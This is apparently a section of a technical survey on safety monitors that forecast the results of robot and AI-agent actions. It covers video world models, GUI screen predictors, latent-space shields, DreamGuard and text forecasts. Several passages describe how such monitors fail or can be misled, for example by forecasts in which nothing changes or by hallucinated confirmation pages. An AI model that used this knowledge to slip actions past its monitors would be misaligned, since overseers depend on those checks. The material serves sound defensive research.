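Roboticists have worked with predicted images for about a decade. In 2016 Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine published a method known as visual foresight, in which a robot learns to predict video by training on recordings of its own attempts to push objects. A user marks a point on an object and where it should go. The system predicts a short video for each of many possible pushes, carries out the start of the most promising push, takes a new picture and repeats. Like the safety filters in the previous section, this is model-predictive control, but it uses video frames in place of named variables.

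Current video models first train on huge collections of ordinary video, so they can depict objects that the robot has never handled. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used one to test robots at Google DeepMind. They further trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The resulting simulator takes a picture of the scene and the robot's upcoming poses, and generates the video that four cameras would record. The robot's policy, the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements, then runs on these generated frames instead of real ones.

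The researchers tested the simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box. People watched each eight-second generated video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones. However, the predicted rates were too low, so a monitor that treated them as probabilities would underestimate the robot's chance of success.

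The researchers also tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would reduce performance least and new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions.

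For the safety tests, the researchers generated pictures of tabletop scenes that contained a hazard and paired each with an ambiguous request. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a safety layer can refuse those without a forecast. In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving the scissors. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

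This is good evidence that a video model can reveal dangers nobody had listed in advance. But the paper gives examples of unsafe behaviour without rates, so it doesn't show how many dangers the simulator missed or invented. The success rates are also averages over many trials, whereas a monitor has to judge one action at a time. In one of the faulty videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. An error like that might cause a false alarm, and if a real hand vanished from the video, the monitor might allow a dangerous movement. Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, so predictions about the open bag of sweets may be unreliable.

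### How ViMo separates text from graphics

Phone and computer screens are full of small text, which image generators have often garbled. A slightly misshapen leaf still looks like a leaf, but a slightly misshapen 3 may look like an 8. ViMo therefore predicts the graphics and the text separately:

1. Text-recognition software finds the words on the current screen, and a program covers each piece of text with a white box with a black border. Fixed text, such as the letters on a keyboard, stays in the picture.
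2. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, receives the masked screen and a description of the action, such as "click the plus icon". It draws the next screen with empty boxes where the text should go.
3. A program finds the boxes by their colour and shape and numbers them.
4. A language model identifies the boxes whose text will stay the same, and the program copies those parts from the current screen. For each remaining box, the language model works out its role on the page and then writes its text.
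5. A program prints the text in the boxes, using the largest font that fits.

Luo and colleagues asked 70 people to rate 80 generated screens. The raters judged that 91% of ViMo's screens followed correctly from the action, compared with 59% for a diffusion model that drew text and graphics together. ViMo's main remaining fault is that it sometimes draws a text box so badly that it fails to recognise the box and leaves it empty.

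The same study is a reason to be cautious about automatic judges. Luo and colleagues also had a language model with no special training write the next screen as web code, then rendered the result. An automatic judge accepted 86% of these screens as correct results of the action, while people accepted 11%. The researchers think people found the pages unrealistic or incoherent. A monitor can pass a predicted image to any judge that reads images, but the verdict may depend heavily on which judge it uses.

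### Predicting the page's code

Instead of generating pixels directly, a model can write code that a browser renders as an image. Xu and colleagues, who compared four forecast formats on mobile tasks, describe this approach as a response to the distorted text and broken layouts of generated pixels. The browser draws every letter cleanly, so the model only has to choose the right letters.

gWorld, which Koh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, introduced, does this with a single vision-language model, meaning one that reads both pictures and text. The model receives a screenshot and the action, including the coordinates of any tap. It writes a short explanation of what will change, followed by a complete web page in HTML. So gWorld makes a forecast in words on the way to its image.

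Training such a model requires examples of next screens written as code, but recordings of phone use usually contain only screenshots. Koh and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, convert about 260,000 recorded screens into HTML. They also had it write the explanations, giving it the real next screen so that the explanations would be accurate.

*Code2World* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar plan with about 80,000 examples and added a second stage of training. In that stage, the model wrote several versions of each page, a browser rendered them, and an automatic judge gave each version two rewards, one for matching the real next screen and one for being a logical result of the action. With the first reward alone, the model put more elements in the right place, but its score for following logically from the action barely improved, from 78.5 to 78.9. The second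 reward alone raised that score to 88.2, and the two together raised it to 94.3.

### Screens that look right

Koh and colleagues compared gWorld with two open-weight image generators on six sets of recorded phone actions. Three vision-language models judged whether each predicted screen was consistent with the action. Predictions from the two sizes of gWorld passed 74.9% and 79.6% of the time, while those from the image generators passed 13.4% and 25.8% of the time.

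However, the better image generator, Emu3.5, scored 70.5% on visual similarity to the real next screen, about the same as gWorld's 70.3% and 71.4%. Most actions on a phone change little of the screen, so a generator can score well by returning the current screen almost unchanged, as Emu3.5 often did. This error is especially harmful in a safety monitor, because a forecast in which nothing happens makes every action look harmless.

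Stronger commercial image generators do much better. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 92.6 for how well its predicted images followed from the action, close to Code2World's 94.3. The gap may overstate Code2World's lead, because the model that judged the tests also provided the rewards during Code2World's training.

A later benchmark, *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reverses the ranking. It replays 500 recorded phone tasks and uses each predicted screen as the starting point for the next prediction, so errors build up and the scores are not comparable with the single-step results above. The table gives scores out of 100 for models that received only the current screen and the action.

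| Model | Output | Follows from the action | Looks usable | Right elements in the right places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | Pixels | 65.9 | 99.9 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Pixels | 69.6 | 92.2 | 13.3 |
| ViMo | Pixels with separate text | 41.0 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Code | 62.0 | 99.6 | 13.0 |
| Code2World | Code | 35.4 | 95.8 | 6.7 |
| gWorld (larger version) | Code | 19.5 | 91.9 | 5.0 |

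Newer image generators have largely overcome the problem that ViMo and gWorld set out to solve, and they beat both specialised code models here. Their remaining errors are harder to spot. Nearly all of GPT Image 2's screens were readable and coherent enough to use, but they seldom matched the real ones in detail. Fu and colleagues describe forecasts that switch to the wrong app, show an action's effect a step late, leave out something the user has saved, or redraw the home screen without the app needed for the task.

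Generated screens can contain a lot of accurate information about how software behaves. For *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), the Hunyuan AI Data Team used GPT Image 2 to produce 79,266 training examples for computer agents without running any of the software shown. After training on them, an agent's average score on OSWorld, a set of real desktop tasks, rose from 33.0% to 40.8%. But a language model described each change before the image generator drew it, so much of the forecasting was done in words. The team also filtered out defective examples. A monitor can reject a forecast that looks defective, but it must still decide what to do about the action.

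### The speed gap

Koh and colleagues report that the smaller gWorld model takes 0.55 seconds per screen, including 0.3 seconds for rendering, while ViMo takes about 160 seconds. That would make gWorld 291 times as fast.

The real speed gap between ViMo and gWorld is probably smaller. Luo and colleagues (2025) report that in their own tests, ViMo took 8 seconds for the graphics and 30 seconds for the text. A request covering three actions took about two minutes, or roughly 40 seconds per screen. They ran ViMo on a V100, a much older graphics processor than the four H200s that ran gWorld.

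The time given for gWorld may also be too low. Koh and colleagues derive the 0.25 seconds for writing a page from a speed of 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 5,000 tokens per page. Systems normally reach such speeds only by working on many pages at once, so a monitor could wait considerably longer for a single page. Generating code is still likely to be much faster than running ViMo's separate models, which must run one after another.

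*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) makes a more basic objection to both methods, arguing that predicting a whole screen wastes computation on many visual details that don't affect which action to choose. Many safety checks don't depend on these details either. For example, a monitor doesn't need the shop's logo to decide whether a payment is too large.

### One wrong digit

Suppose an agent may spend up to $200 without asking, and its next tap will make a payment of $980. If the forecast shows $180, the monitor will allow the tap. The forecast amount is wrong by only one digit, which at 30 by 45 pixels takes up about 0.05% of a 1,080 by 2,400 pixel phone screen. Another forecast might get the amount right but show the wrong advertisement across a quarter of the screen. It would have up to 480 times as many wrong pixels, but the monitor would reach the correct verdict.

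On average pixel error, the first forecast would score as almost perfect and the second as poor. Training a generator to reduce that error would also do little to make it get the digit right. Developers of a safety monitor would need to measure errors in amounts, recipients and selected options separately from errors in the rest of the picture.

Predicting text separately, or predicting code that is then rendered, makes the digits legible, but they can still be wrong. If the delivery charge is not on the current screen, the model has to guess the total. Koh and colleagues count gWorld's ability to fill a predicted inbox with realistic emails as a strength. That is useful for training agents on a simulated phone, but a monitor would be judging messages that do not exist. When Luo and colleagues gave ViMo the action "add a file" in a clock app, it drew a file-selection window in the style of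 Google Drive. They present this as a sign that the model generalises to new situations, but a monitor would have received a convincing picture of a feature that the app probably lacks.

Garbled text in a predicted screen at least gives the monitor a reason to stop and ask the user, which a clear but false screen does not. Zheng and colleagues caution that a world model that hallucinates safety cues could mislead an agent into a harmful action. For example, an agent might be about to tap "Delete account" in an app that deletes the account immediately. If the forecast shows an "Are you sure?" page, which many apps have, the monitor may allow the tap because the forecast implies there will be another chance to intervene.

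### Code that a program can query

Rendered code combines an image forecast with a structured one. A person or a vision-language model can look at the rendered page, while a program can search the code behind it. To enforce the $200 limit, the program could find the amount next to the word "Total", convert it to a number and compare it with the limit, without reading digits from a picture. For the shared folder in the first section, it could check whether the predicted sharing window has "Anyone with the link" selected. Koh and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues used only the rendered pictures in their experiments with agents, so they did not test this advantage.

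Such a query is less dependable than one on the app's own data, partly because the amount it returns is still a prediction. The model also generates its own code for the page from a screenshot, so it may label the amount "Total" in one forecast and "Amount due" in the next, and the program has to recognise both.

Code cannot reproduce photographs, so gWorld replaces them with simple drawn shapes, and Code2World uses a grey box with a label such as "[IMG: Red Shoe]". This hardly affected gWorld's accuracy. Its larger model passed 75.0% of the time on photo-realistic screens, such as camera views, which made up about 17% of the test, and 79.7% of the time on other screens.

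However, that test measured whether the screen followed from the action, and safety may depend on what a photograph shows. If an agent is about to post a picture from the user's gallery, a monitor that sees only a grey box labelled "photo" cannot tell that the picture shows a passport. Koh and colleagues suggest that future systems could combine code with other techniques for such cases. When the photograph is already on the current screen, the system could simply copy it into the predicted page, much as ViMo copies text that will not change.

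## The case for predicting in a learned latent space

Forecasting an image requires predicting every pixel, although most pixels are irrelevant to safety. A monitor can instead predict only a latent vector, without generating an image.

The vector is usually short, so the prediction takes little computation and a monitor can examine hundreds of possible futures before it allows an action. Engineers can also train the networks on examples of danger, so the vector keeps faint signs of trouble that a general-purpose forecast might drop. The biggest advantage is that nobody has to write the hazard as an equation. For the open bag of sweets, a latent model learns from recordings how the sweets move, and people only have to mark the pictures in which sweets are on the table.

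In exchange, the monitor loses the proofs that come with a shield.

### The encoder, the transition model and the classifier

The encoder turns each observation into a vector $z$, often using a summary of earlier steps, since a single picture doesn't show how fast a bag is moving. The transition model then predicts the next vector from $z$ and the proposed action. Many transition models produce a probability distribution over next vectors, so a monitor can draw several samples and see how much the outcome varies.

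Training these two networks takes recordings of observations and actions but no safety labels. Training compares each predicted vector with the one the encoder computes from the real next observation. An encoder that gave every observation the same vector would make every prediction perfect but useless. Many systems prevent this by adding a decoder, a network that must reconstruct the observation from the vector during training. Others use an encoder already trained on a large collection of images and leave it unchanged. Either way, the monitor doesn't have to generate images while it is running.

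The classifier can be very small. In one of the tests by Nakamura and colleagues, it had two layers and 16 hidden units. It gives each vector a score $\ell(z)$, and training pushes the scores of safe examples above a small positive number and those of failures below the negative of that number. The score plays the same role as the distance to the wall in the cart example. People only need to label failures they can see. They don't have to mark the earlier moment at which a spill becomes unavoidable, because the monitor can compute it by running the transition model forward.

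### From an exact simulator to imagined futures

Giacobbe and Kroening's Atari shield tried every continuation in an exact emulator, so it could look only a few steps ahead and worked only in environments that somebody had already programmed. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaced the emulator with a learned latent model and the full search with sampling. Its method, latent shielding, builds on Dreamer, an agent that trains partly inside its own world model.

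Before each action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 continuations in which the agent follows its usual policy with a little random variation. A classifier checks every simulated state. If the share of continuations with a violation is above a threshold, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none passes, it picks one at random. Sampling the agent's likely behavior saves a lot of computation, but it means that the shield, like ProbGuard, estimates whether this agent will commit a violation if it goes on as usual. It may therefore block an action from which a more careful agent could have recovered.

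In one test, an agent had to reach targets on a grid while avoiding red squares, and it saw the grid only as an image. The shield used a learned model to look two steps ahead. On a fixed grid, the agent entered 0.30 red squares per 500-step episode with the shield and 2.25 without it. On grids that changed between episodes, it entered 4.5 with the shield and 33.7 without it. The learned model prevented most violations, but a shield with access to the real simulator prevented all of them in both versions.

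In the other test, a car with unreliable controls had to stop as close as possible to the edge of a cliff. When the controls had a 50% chance of sticking at each step, the car went over the edge 0.18 times per episode with the latent shield, 0.22 times with the simulator-based shield, and 0.54 times without a shield. The difference between the two shields is small compared with the variation between episodes, but the simulator-based shield sampled 1,024 continuations per step.

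A latent shield also has to learn which states are unsafe, and in these experiments it learned this from agents entering them. On the changing grids, agents with the shield entered red squares about 14,000 times during training, only 8% less often than agents without one. An untrained classifier can even make things worse, because it may label everything as unsafe and keep the agent from exploring at all. He et al. therefore left the shield off at first and phased it in. The shields in the water-tank example worked from the agent's first step, which a shield can't do if it has to learn from the same experience as the agent.

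### A critic for what lies beyond the horizon

Errors in a learned model build up as it predicts further ahead, which limits how far ahead it can usefully predict. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore stops after 15 imagined steps and uses a safety critic for the rest. The critic is a network that estimates, from the last imagined vector, how much the agent's policy will violate safety constraints after that point. This lets the shield check for violations over 30 steps.

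The shield combines the two parts by assigning each imagined future a cost. A violation adds a fixed amount $C$, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1 once for each step before it. A violation at step $T$ therefore adds $\gamma^{T-1}C$, and an earlier one adds more. The critic's estimate adds the cost of the steps that the model did not imagine. If the total is below $\gamma^{T-1}C$ and the predicted costs are right, the future contains no violation in its first $T$ steps.

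The shield simulates 512 such futures and allows the action if at least 99% of them are safe, which means at most five can be unsafe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over. The target is a 90% chance of staying safe, and the other nine percentage points are a margin for error in the estimate.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many samples such an estimate needs. With a perfect world model, the estimated probability is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of samples $m$ satisfies

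$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For 512 samples and $\epsilon = 0.09$, this gives a confidence of 99.95%. A learned model needs four times as many samples for the same confidence, so 512 samples give only about 75%. The proof also assumes that, in every state, the model's predicted probabilities of what comes next are very close to the real ones. For 15 imagined steps, the total variation distance between them (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) can be at most 0.09/15 = 0.006. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption strong, and more sampling cannot make up for a model that violates it.

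They tested the shield on five Atari games with the safety labels that Giacobbe and Kroening had used. It reduced violations during training in all five. Violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in the martial-arts game Kung-Fu Master, but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in the racing game Enduro. Rainbow, an unshielded agent of a different type, had fewer violations in Enduro than the shielded agent, at 108,000. Because compute was limited, each agent was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

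The shielded agent's best score was also much higher in some games, such as 145,550 instead of 4,860 in Seaquest. In these games, avoiding violations mostly helps the agent survive and score. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) studies simulated robots whose most rewarding route may cross a hazard. Blocking actions alone doesn't change the task policy's plan, so it can steer towards the hazard again each time the shield brakes. Adding a penalty for expected violations to the task policy's training made learning more stable.

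### The unsafe set in latent space

Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filters find out whether any safe way forward exists, whatever the agent would normally do. They take the equation for the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and replace the state $s$ with the latent vector $z$:

$$V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(\hat z')]\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the transition model's distribution of next vectors $\hat z'$ after action $a$. As before, a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. At run time, the filter forecasts the vector one step after the proposed action and looks up its value. If the value is too low, a safety policy that maximises $V$ takes over.

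A vector with hundreds of numbers has too many dimensions for a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates $V$ inside the world model. In the first test, each practice run started from a real observation and lasted only 25 steps, which kept it from drifting into vectors that don't correspond to anything real.

The learning method also needs a discount $\gamma$, which makes distant failures count for less:

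$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(\hat z')]\}$$

This somewhat limits how far ahead the filter can warn. Suppose a spill is already certain but $k$ steps away, and the margin is 1 until the spill and −1 from then on. The value is then $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is negative only if the spill is at most 13 steps away, so a filter that intervenes at zero would not react until then. In their trials with robot arms, Nakamura and colleagues intervened at values of 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors and delays. In this example, a threshold of 0.3 would extend the warning to 20 steps.

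The first test used a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The car's state consists of three numbers, so a grid method can compute the unsafe set almost exactly. The latent filter received only small camera images and the car's heading, and it learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving.

The image-based filter's verdicts closely matched the exact solution, with an F1 score of 0.984. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of states labelled safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe states that were labelled safe). A filter trained the same way but given the car's true position scored 0.987. The image-based filter was more cautious. It missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states and wrongly rejected 2.7% of the safe ones, while the other filter missed 5% and wrongly rejected 1%.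 From 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable, the image-based filter's safety policy avoided it 240 times and the other filter's policy 246 times.

This is good evidence that moving the calculation into latent space does little harm when the recordings cover the whole problem. But when all right turns were removed from the recordings, the filter treated states as unsafe if turning right was the only way out.

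In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have made the task impossible. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the accident until step 28, when they had fallen.

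Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the others. SQRL, which estimates the risk of a violation, got down to 22% with the same world model, but only at a setting where the arm failed to finish 70% of its runs. The latent filter's trade-off between safety and task completion was much better, although toppling a block in one of every five runs is still a lot.

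The third test used a real robot arm and a bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. To create a robot that needed supervision, the researchers trained it on people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. If the filter had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

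The filter did not interfere with a well-trained robot, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. When a person steered the arm, the filter stopped a sharp upward pull on the closed end but only slowed a sideways one. A fixed rule against lifting the bag by that end would have forbidden both.

The forecast in this test was not very compact. The encoder, an existing image network called DINOv2, describes a camera image with 98,304 numbers (256 vectors of 384 each), half as many as the image itself. The system still ran 15 times a second, but how much computation a latent space saves, if any, depends on the encoder.

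The filter also worked with Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar objects, but the transition model had not been trained on how they move. They also point out that the model needs examples of the accident it is supposed to predict. Researchers can safely spill sweets 150 times, but they would not want to collect 150 recordings of a robot injuring someone.

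### A safety rule in the form of a picture

A classifier fixes the safety rule in advance, so changing the rule requires new labels and a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the rule at run time by supplying an image of what should not happen. For example, to stop a robot from sweeping chocolates into the left corner of a table, the user could supply a photograph of chocolates there. The user could later forbid the right corner instead.

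The system encodes a picture of what the user has forbidden and treats a predicted state as a failure if its vector is too similar to the picture's vector. Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold from labelled pairs of images. During training, the system treats random images from the recordings as if a user had forbidden them, so a single value function covers many possible rules.

Similarity in the original latent space was a poor guide to danger, because two images can be alike in ways that have nothing to do with the safety rule. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network, the projector, to keep the features that matter to the rule. On the simulated car, the filter missed 8.2% of the unsafe states with the projector and 48% without it. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle missed 4.1%, so the flexible filter missed more unsafe states. In driving tests, the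 two performed about equally well, with the flexible filter avoiding a collision from 92.4% of starting points and the fixed one from 90.8%.

On the real sweeping task, the researchers compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for a different part of the table. When the forbidden spot lay between two of these parts, only AnySafe detected the danger.

This approach reintroduces named variables through the training labels, because the projector learned similarity from the positions of the car and the chocolates. These labels work for rules about where things are, but a rule specified by a picture of spilled coffee would need labels that measure how alike two spills are. AnySafe also handles only pictures like those in its training recordings.

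Li's (2026) master's thesis, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, applies latent filters to a walking robot, the Unitree G1. A humanoid has too many joints for the filter to control each one, so the filter adjusts only the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, which a separate controller converts into steps. In the tests, a simple program steered the robot towards its goal and ignored the bins near its path.

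Li compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both. Using both gave the highest success rate, the fewest collisions and the widest clearance from obstacles, which makes sense because the scanner measures distances that can only be inferred from a camera image. Li trained the filters in a simulated copy of the laboratory, then fine-tuned them on recordings from the physical robot before using them on it.

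The hazard in this case is easy to define, since the training signal is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The purpose of the latent space is to handle raw sensor data. Li's filter can predict the next vector first, but it doesn't have to, because its value function can score the current vector and the proposed command together.

### DreamGuard and agents that use software

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies latent forecasting to language-model agents that call software tools. Its monitor takes the task, the latest observation and the proposed action as text input. The monitor is fast mainly because it doesn't generate text.

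1. A language model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, reads the text. DreamGuard takes the activity inside one of its layers and condenses it into 2,560 numbers. The language model itself stays unchanged throughout.
2. A recurrent network updates a memory of 1,024 numbers, together with 32 random variables that represent uncertainty. The memory has the same size however long the run gets, so later checks don't need to reread the history.
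3. The network predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action.
4. One small network estimates the immediate hazard, the probability that this action would itself cause harm. Another estimates the risk that has accumulated over the run so far.
5. DreamGuard averages the accumulated risk over recent steps, combines it with the immediate hazard, and lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it.

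The networks first learn to predict the agent's next observation as a vector. They then train on labelled runs, where the target for accumulated risk is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before the harmful step, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps. So DreamGuard learns from the labels to give early warnings and doesn't have to predict several steps in a row.

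To combine the immediate hazard $p_1$ with two running averages of the accumulated risk, $p_2$ and $p_3$, it uses a formula known as noisy-or, with weights $w_i$:

$$S = 1-(1-w_1p_1)(1-w_2p_2)(1-w_3p_3)$$

If all three scores are 0.3 and the weights are 1, the combined score $S$ is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, so several weak signals can add up to a strong one. DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate hazard alone exceeds one threshold and holds it if $S$ exceeds another. It sets both thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs.

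Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on runs from SafetyDrift, the benchmark by Dhodapkar and Pishori, and used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Agent Security Bench (ASB) contains direct and indirect attacks, and ASSE-Security includes data leaks and misuse of passwords. Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with systems including SafePred, which describes outcomes in words, and the guards TRACES, PolicyGuard and AgentDoG-1.5. F1 scores are out of 100, with "unsafe" as the positive class.

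| Benchmark | DreamGuard F1 | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms on safe runs | Time per check | SafePred F1 | SafePred time per check | Best other guard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.4 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.027 s | 45.3 | 7.7 s | 87.1 (TRACES) |
| AgentDojo | 74.9 | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.034 s | 48.8 | 8.0 s | 80.0 (AgentDoG-1.5) |
| ASB | 82.1 | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.023 s | 54.5 | 7.3 s | 70.4 (PolicyGuard) |
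| ASSE-Security | 82.9 | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.016 s | 20.5 | 19.4 s | 79.1 (PolicyGuard) |

A check takes 25 milliseconds on average on an H100 graphics processor, about 1/424 of the time SafePred takes. At that speed, someone using an office assistant would not notice the delay.

### How much the benchmark scores mean

The SafetyDrift result is the most impressive in the table but the least informative. Lin and colleagues don't state how many runs they tested. DreamGuard's percentages are multiples of 1/27, which fits a test of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs in which it missed one unsafe run and raised one false alarm. The early-warning rates of SafePred and four other rivals are multiples of 1/31, so the guards may not all have been tested on the same runs.

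The type of task also predicts most of the answers in this benchmark, as it did for SafetyDrift's own monitor. DreamGuard reads the task instruction, so it could have learned this shortcut. Its false-alarm rate is 3.7%, compared with 12% for flagging every non-technical task, which suggests that it learned something more. But with 27 safe runs, the difference is only about two runs.

For the same reason, DreamGuard's early warnings are hard to interpret. In all the unsafe SafetyDrift runs it caught, it intervened before the harmful step, by an average of 3.6 steps. It may be detecting risk as it builds up, or identifying the kind of task that nearly always ends badly. On the other benchmarks, where most dangers arise from a single action, the average lead was well under one step.

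Lin and colleagues illustrate accumulating risk with a run in which an agent has to update a vulnerable software package. The combined score rises to 0.34 when the agent reads a security report, but falls to 0.007 over the next several steps. It jumps to 0.92 only when the agent proposes to fetch a page from the public index of Python packages. The score does not build up gradually, and a guard that looked only at the proposed action might have reacted at the same moment.

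The label is questionable too, because looking up a package is a normal part of updating it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their labels are based on the type of tool and sometimes overstate the risk of harmless commands. A latent monitor trained on such labels learns their mistakes, and nobody can find the mistaken rule by reading the vector.

The results on the other three benchmarks are stronger evidence, because DreamGuard had not trained on them. It had the best F1 on ASB and ASSE-Security. On AgentDojo it did worse than both AgentDoG-1.5 and Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier that scored 78.3. DreamGuard caught slightly more of the unsafe runs than either, but it stopped 29.4% of the safe ones, compared with 19.6% for AgentDoG-1.5 and 6.3% for Llama Guard. Thresholds that gave few false alarms on SafetyDrift evidently did not suit AgentDojo. Lin and colleagues suggest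 recalibrating with data from the environment where the monitor will be used.

### Whether the forecast itself helps

DreamGuard's results might come mostly from its memory or its training data rather than from its forecast. To find out, Lin and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested each version on ASSE-Security.

| Version | F1 | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82.9 | 77.2% | 9.8% |
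| Scores the current state, with no forecast | 76.3 | 76.1% | 25.4% |
| No memory of earlier steps | 74.7 | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| No training on risk labels for the world model | 77.1 | 64.1% | 2.4% |
| No accumulated-risk score | 80.9 | 83.4% | 24.9% |

Without the forecast, DreamGuard caught nearly as many unsafe runs but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The version without a forecast still received the proposed action, so the forecast seems to help mainly by clearing harmless actions that look suspicious. This is direct evidence for latent forecasting, although it comes from one system and one benchmark.

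SafePred keeps the forecast separate from the judgement. Lin and colleagues object that a forecasting model may leave out the evidence a judge needs unless it is trained to tell safe outcomes from dangerous ones. In their test, training the latent model on risk raised the share of unsafe runs it caught from 64.1% to 77.2%, but also raised false alarms from 2.4% to 9.8%.

The large gap between DreamGuard and SafePred is weaker support for the same argument, since the two differ in much more than the form of the forecast. DreamGuard was trained on labelled runs of tool-using agents. SafePred was built for agents that operate a desktop computer under written policies, so its low scores may be mostly due to the unfamiliar tasks. A fairer comparison would be between DreamGuard and a language forecaster trained on the same labelled runs.

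Lin and colleagues also tested each guard with a working agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases from ASSE-Security. With no guard, 9 of the unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed 49 of the harmless tasks. With SafePred, 20 unsafe cases ended safely, but the agent completed only 35 harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, 35 unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed 47 harmless tasks. The next-best guard, TS-Guard, judges each step without a latent world model. It matched DreamGuard on the harmless tasks and came within three cases of it on the unsafe ones.

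## The case for describing the next state in words

When DreamGuard blocks an action, the user gets a risk score but no description of what would have gone wrong. A monitor that forecasts in words could write "This would email the customer list to an outside address", and the user could judge it without special training.

Organisations write their safety policies in words, so a language model can directly compare a rule such as "never guess a user's password" with a written forecast. To enforce the same rule, a structured monitor needs an engineer to define variables, and a latent monitor needs labelled examples. When the policy changes, somebody only has to edit the written rule.

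A description in words can also include a consequence that barely shows on the screen. In one of SeerGuard's training examples, a tap allows a phone to install apps from external sources. The next screen differs only in the position of a small switch, but the description can include the fact that the phone now accepts unverified apps.

Finally, language models already contain much of the knowledge needed for these forecasts. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, argue that the models have learned from the web how sites are built and what usually follows from an action. A language model can at least make an educated guess about an app it has never operated, whereas a shield's designer has to model each environment separately.

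### Web agents that predict before they click

Two systems from late 2024 introduced this kind of forecast for agents that use websites. Both were designed to help the agent finish its task. Safety came up mainly as a reason not to learn by trial and error, since an agent can't take back a submitted order.

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) begins by testing whether language models can foresee the results of their actions. Each model saw a web page and an action, then had to pick the real next page from two similar candidates. Four leading models of the time did little better than chance, averaging 54.75% where guessing would score 50%. A second test showed that accurate forecasts would be useful. The models had to find the right action among ten, and GPT-4o succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw what each action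 would lead to.

Chae and colleagues trained a world model to predict a short description of what changes between one web page and the next, rather than the whole next page. A page averages about 4,000 tokens and mostly repeats the one before, so a model trained to write it out would mostly learn to copy. To produce the descriptions, they used an algorithm to match the elements of each page with those of the next and list what had been added, deleted or updated. A language model then turned the list into a short description, such as a note that a price had changed. Their agent, WMA, uses the world model to predict the results of several candidate actions and takes the one that a second language model rates highest.

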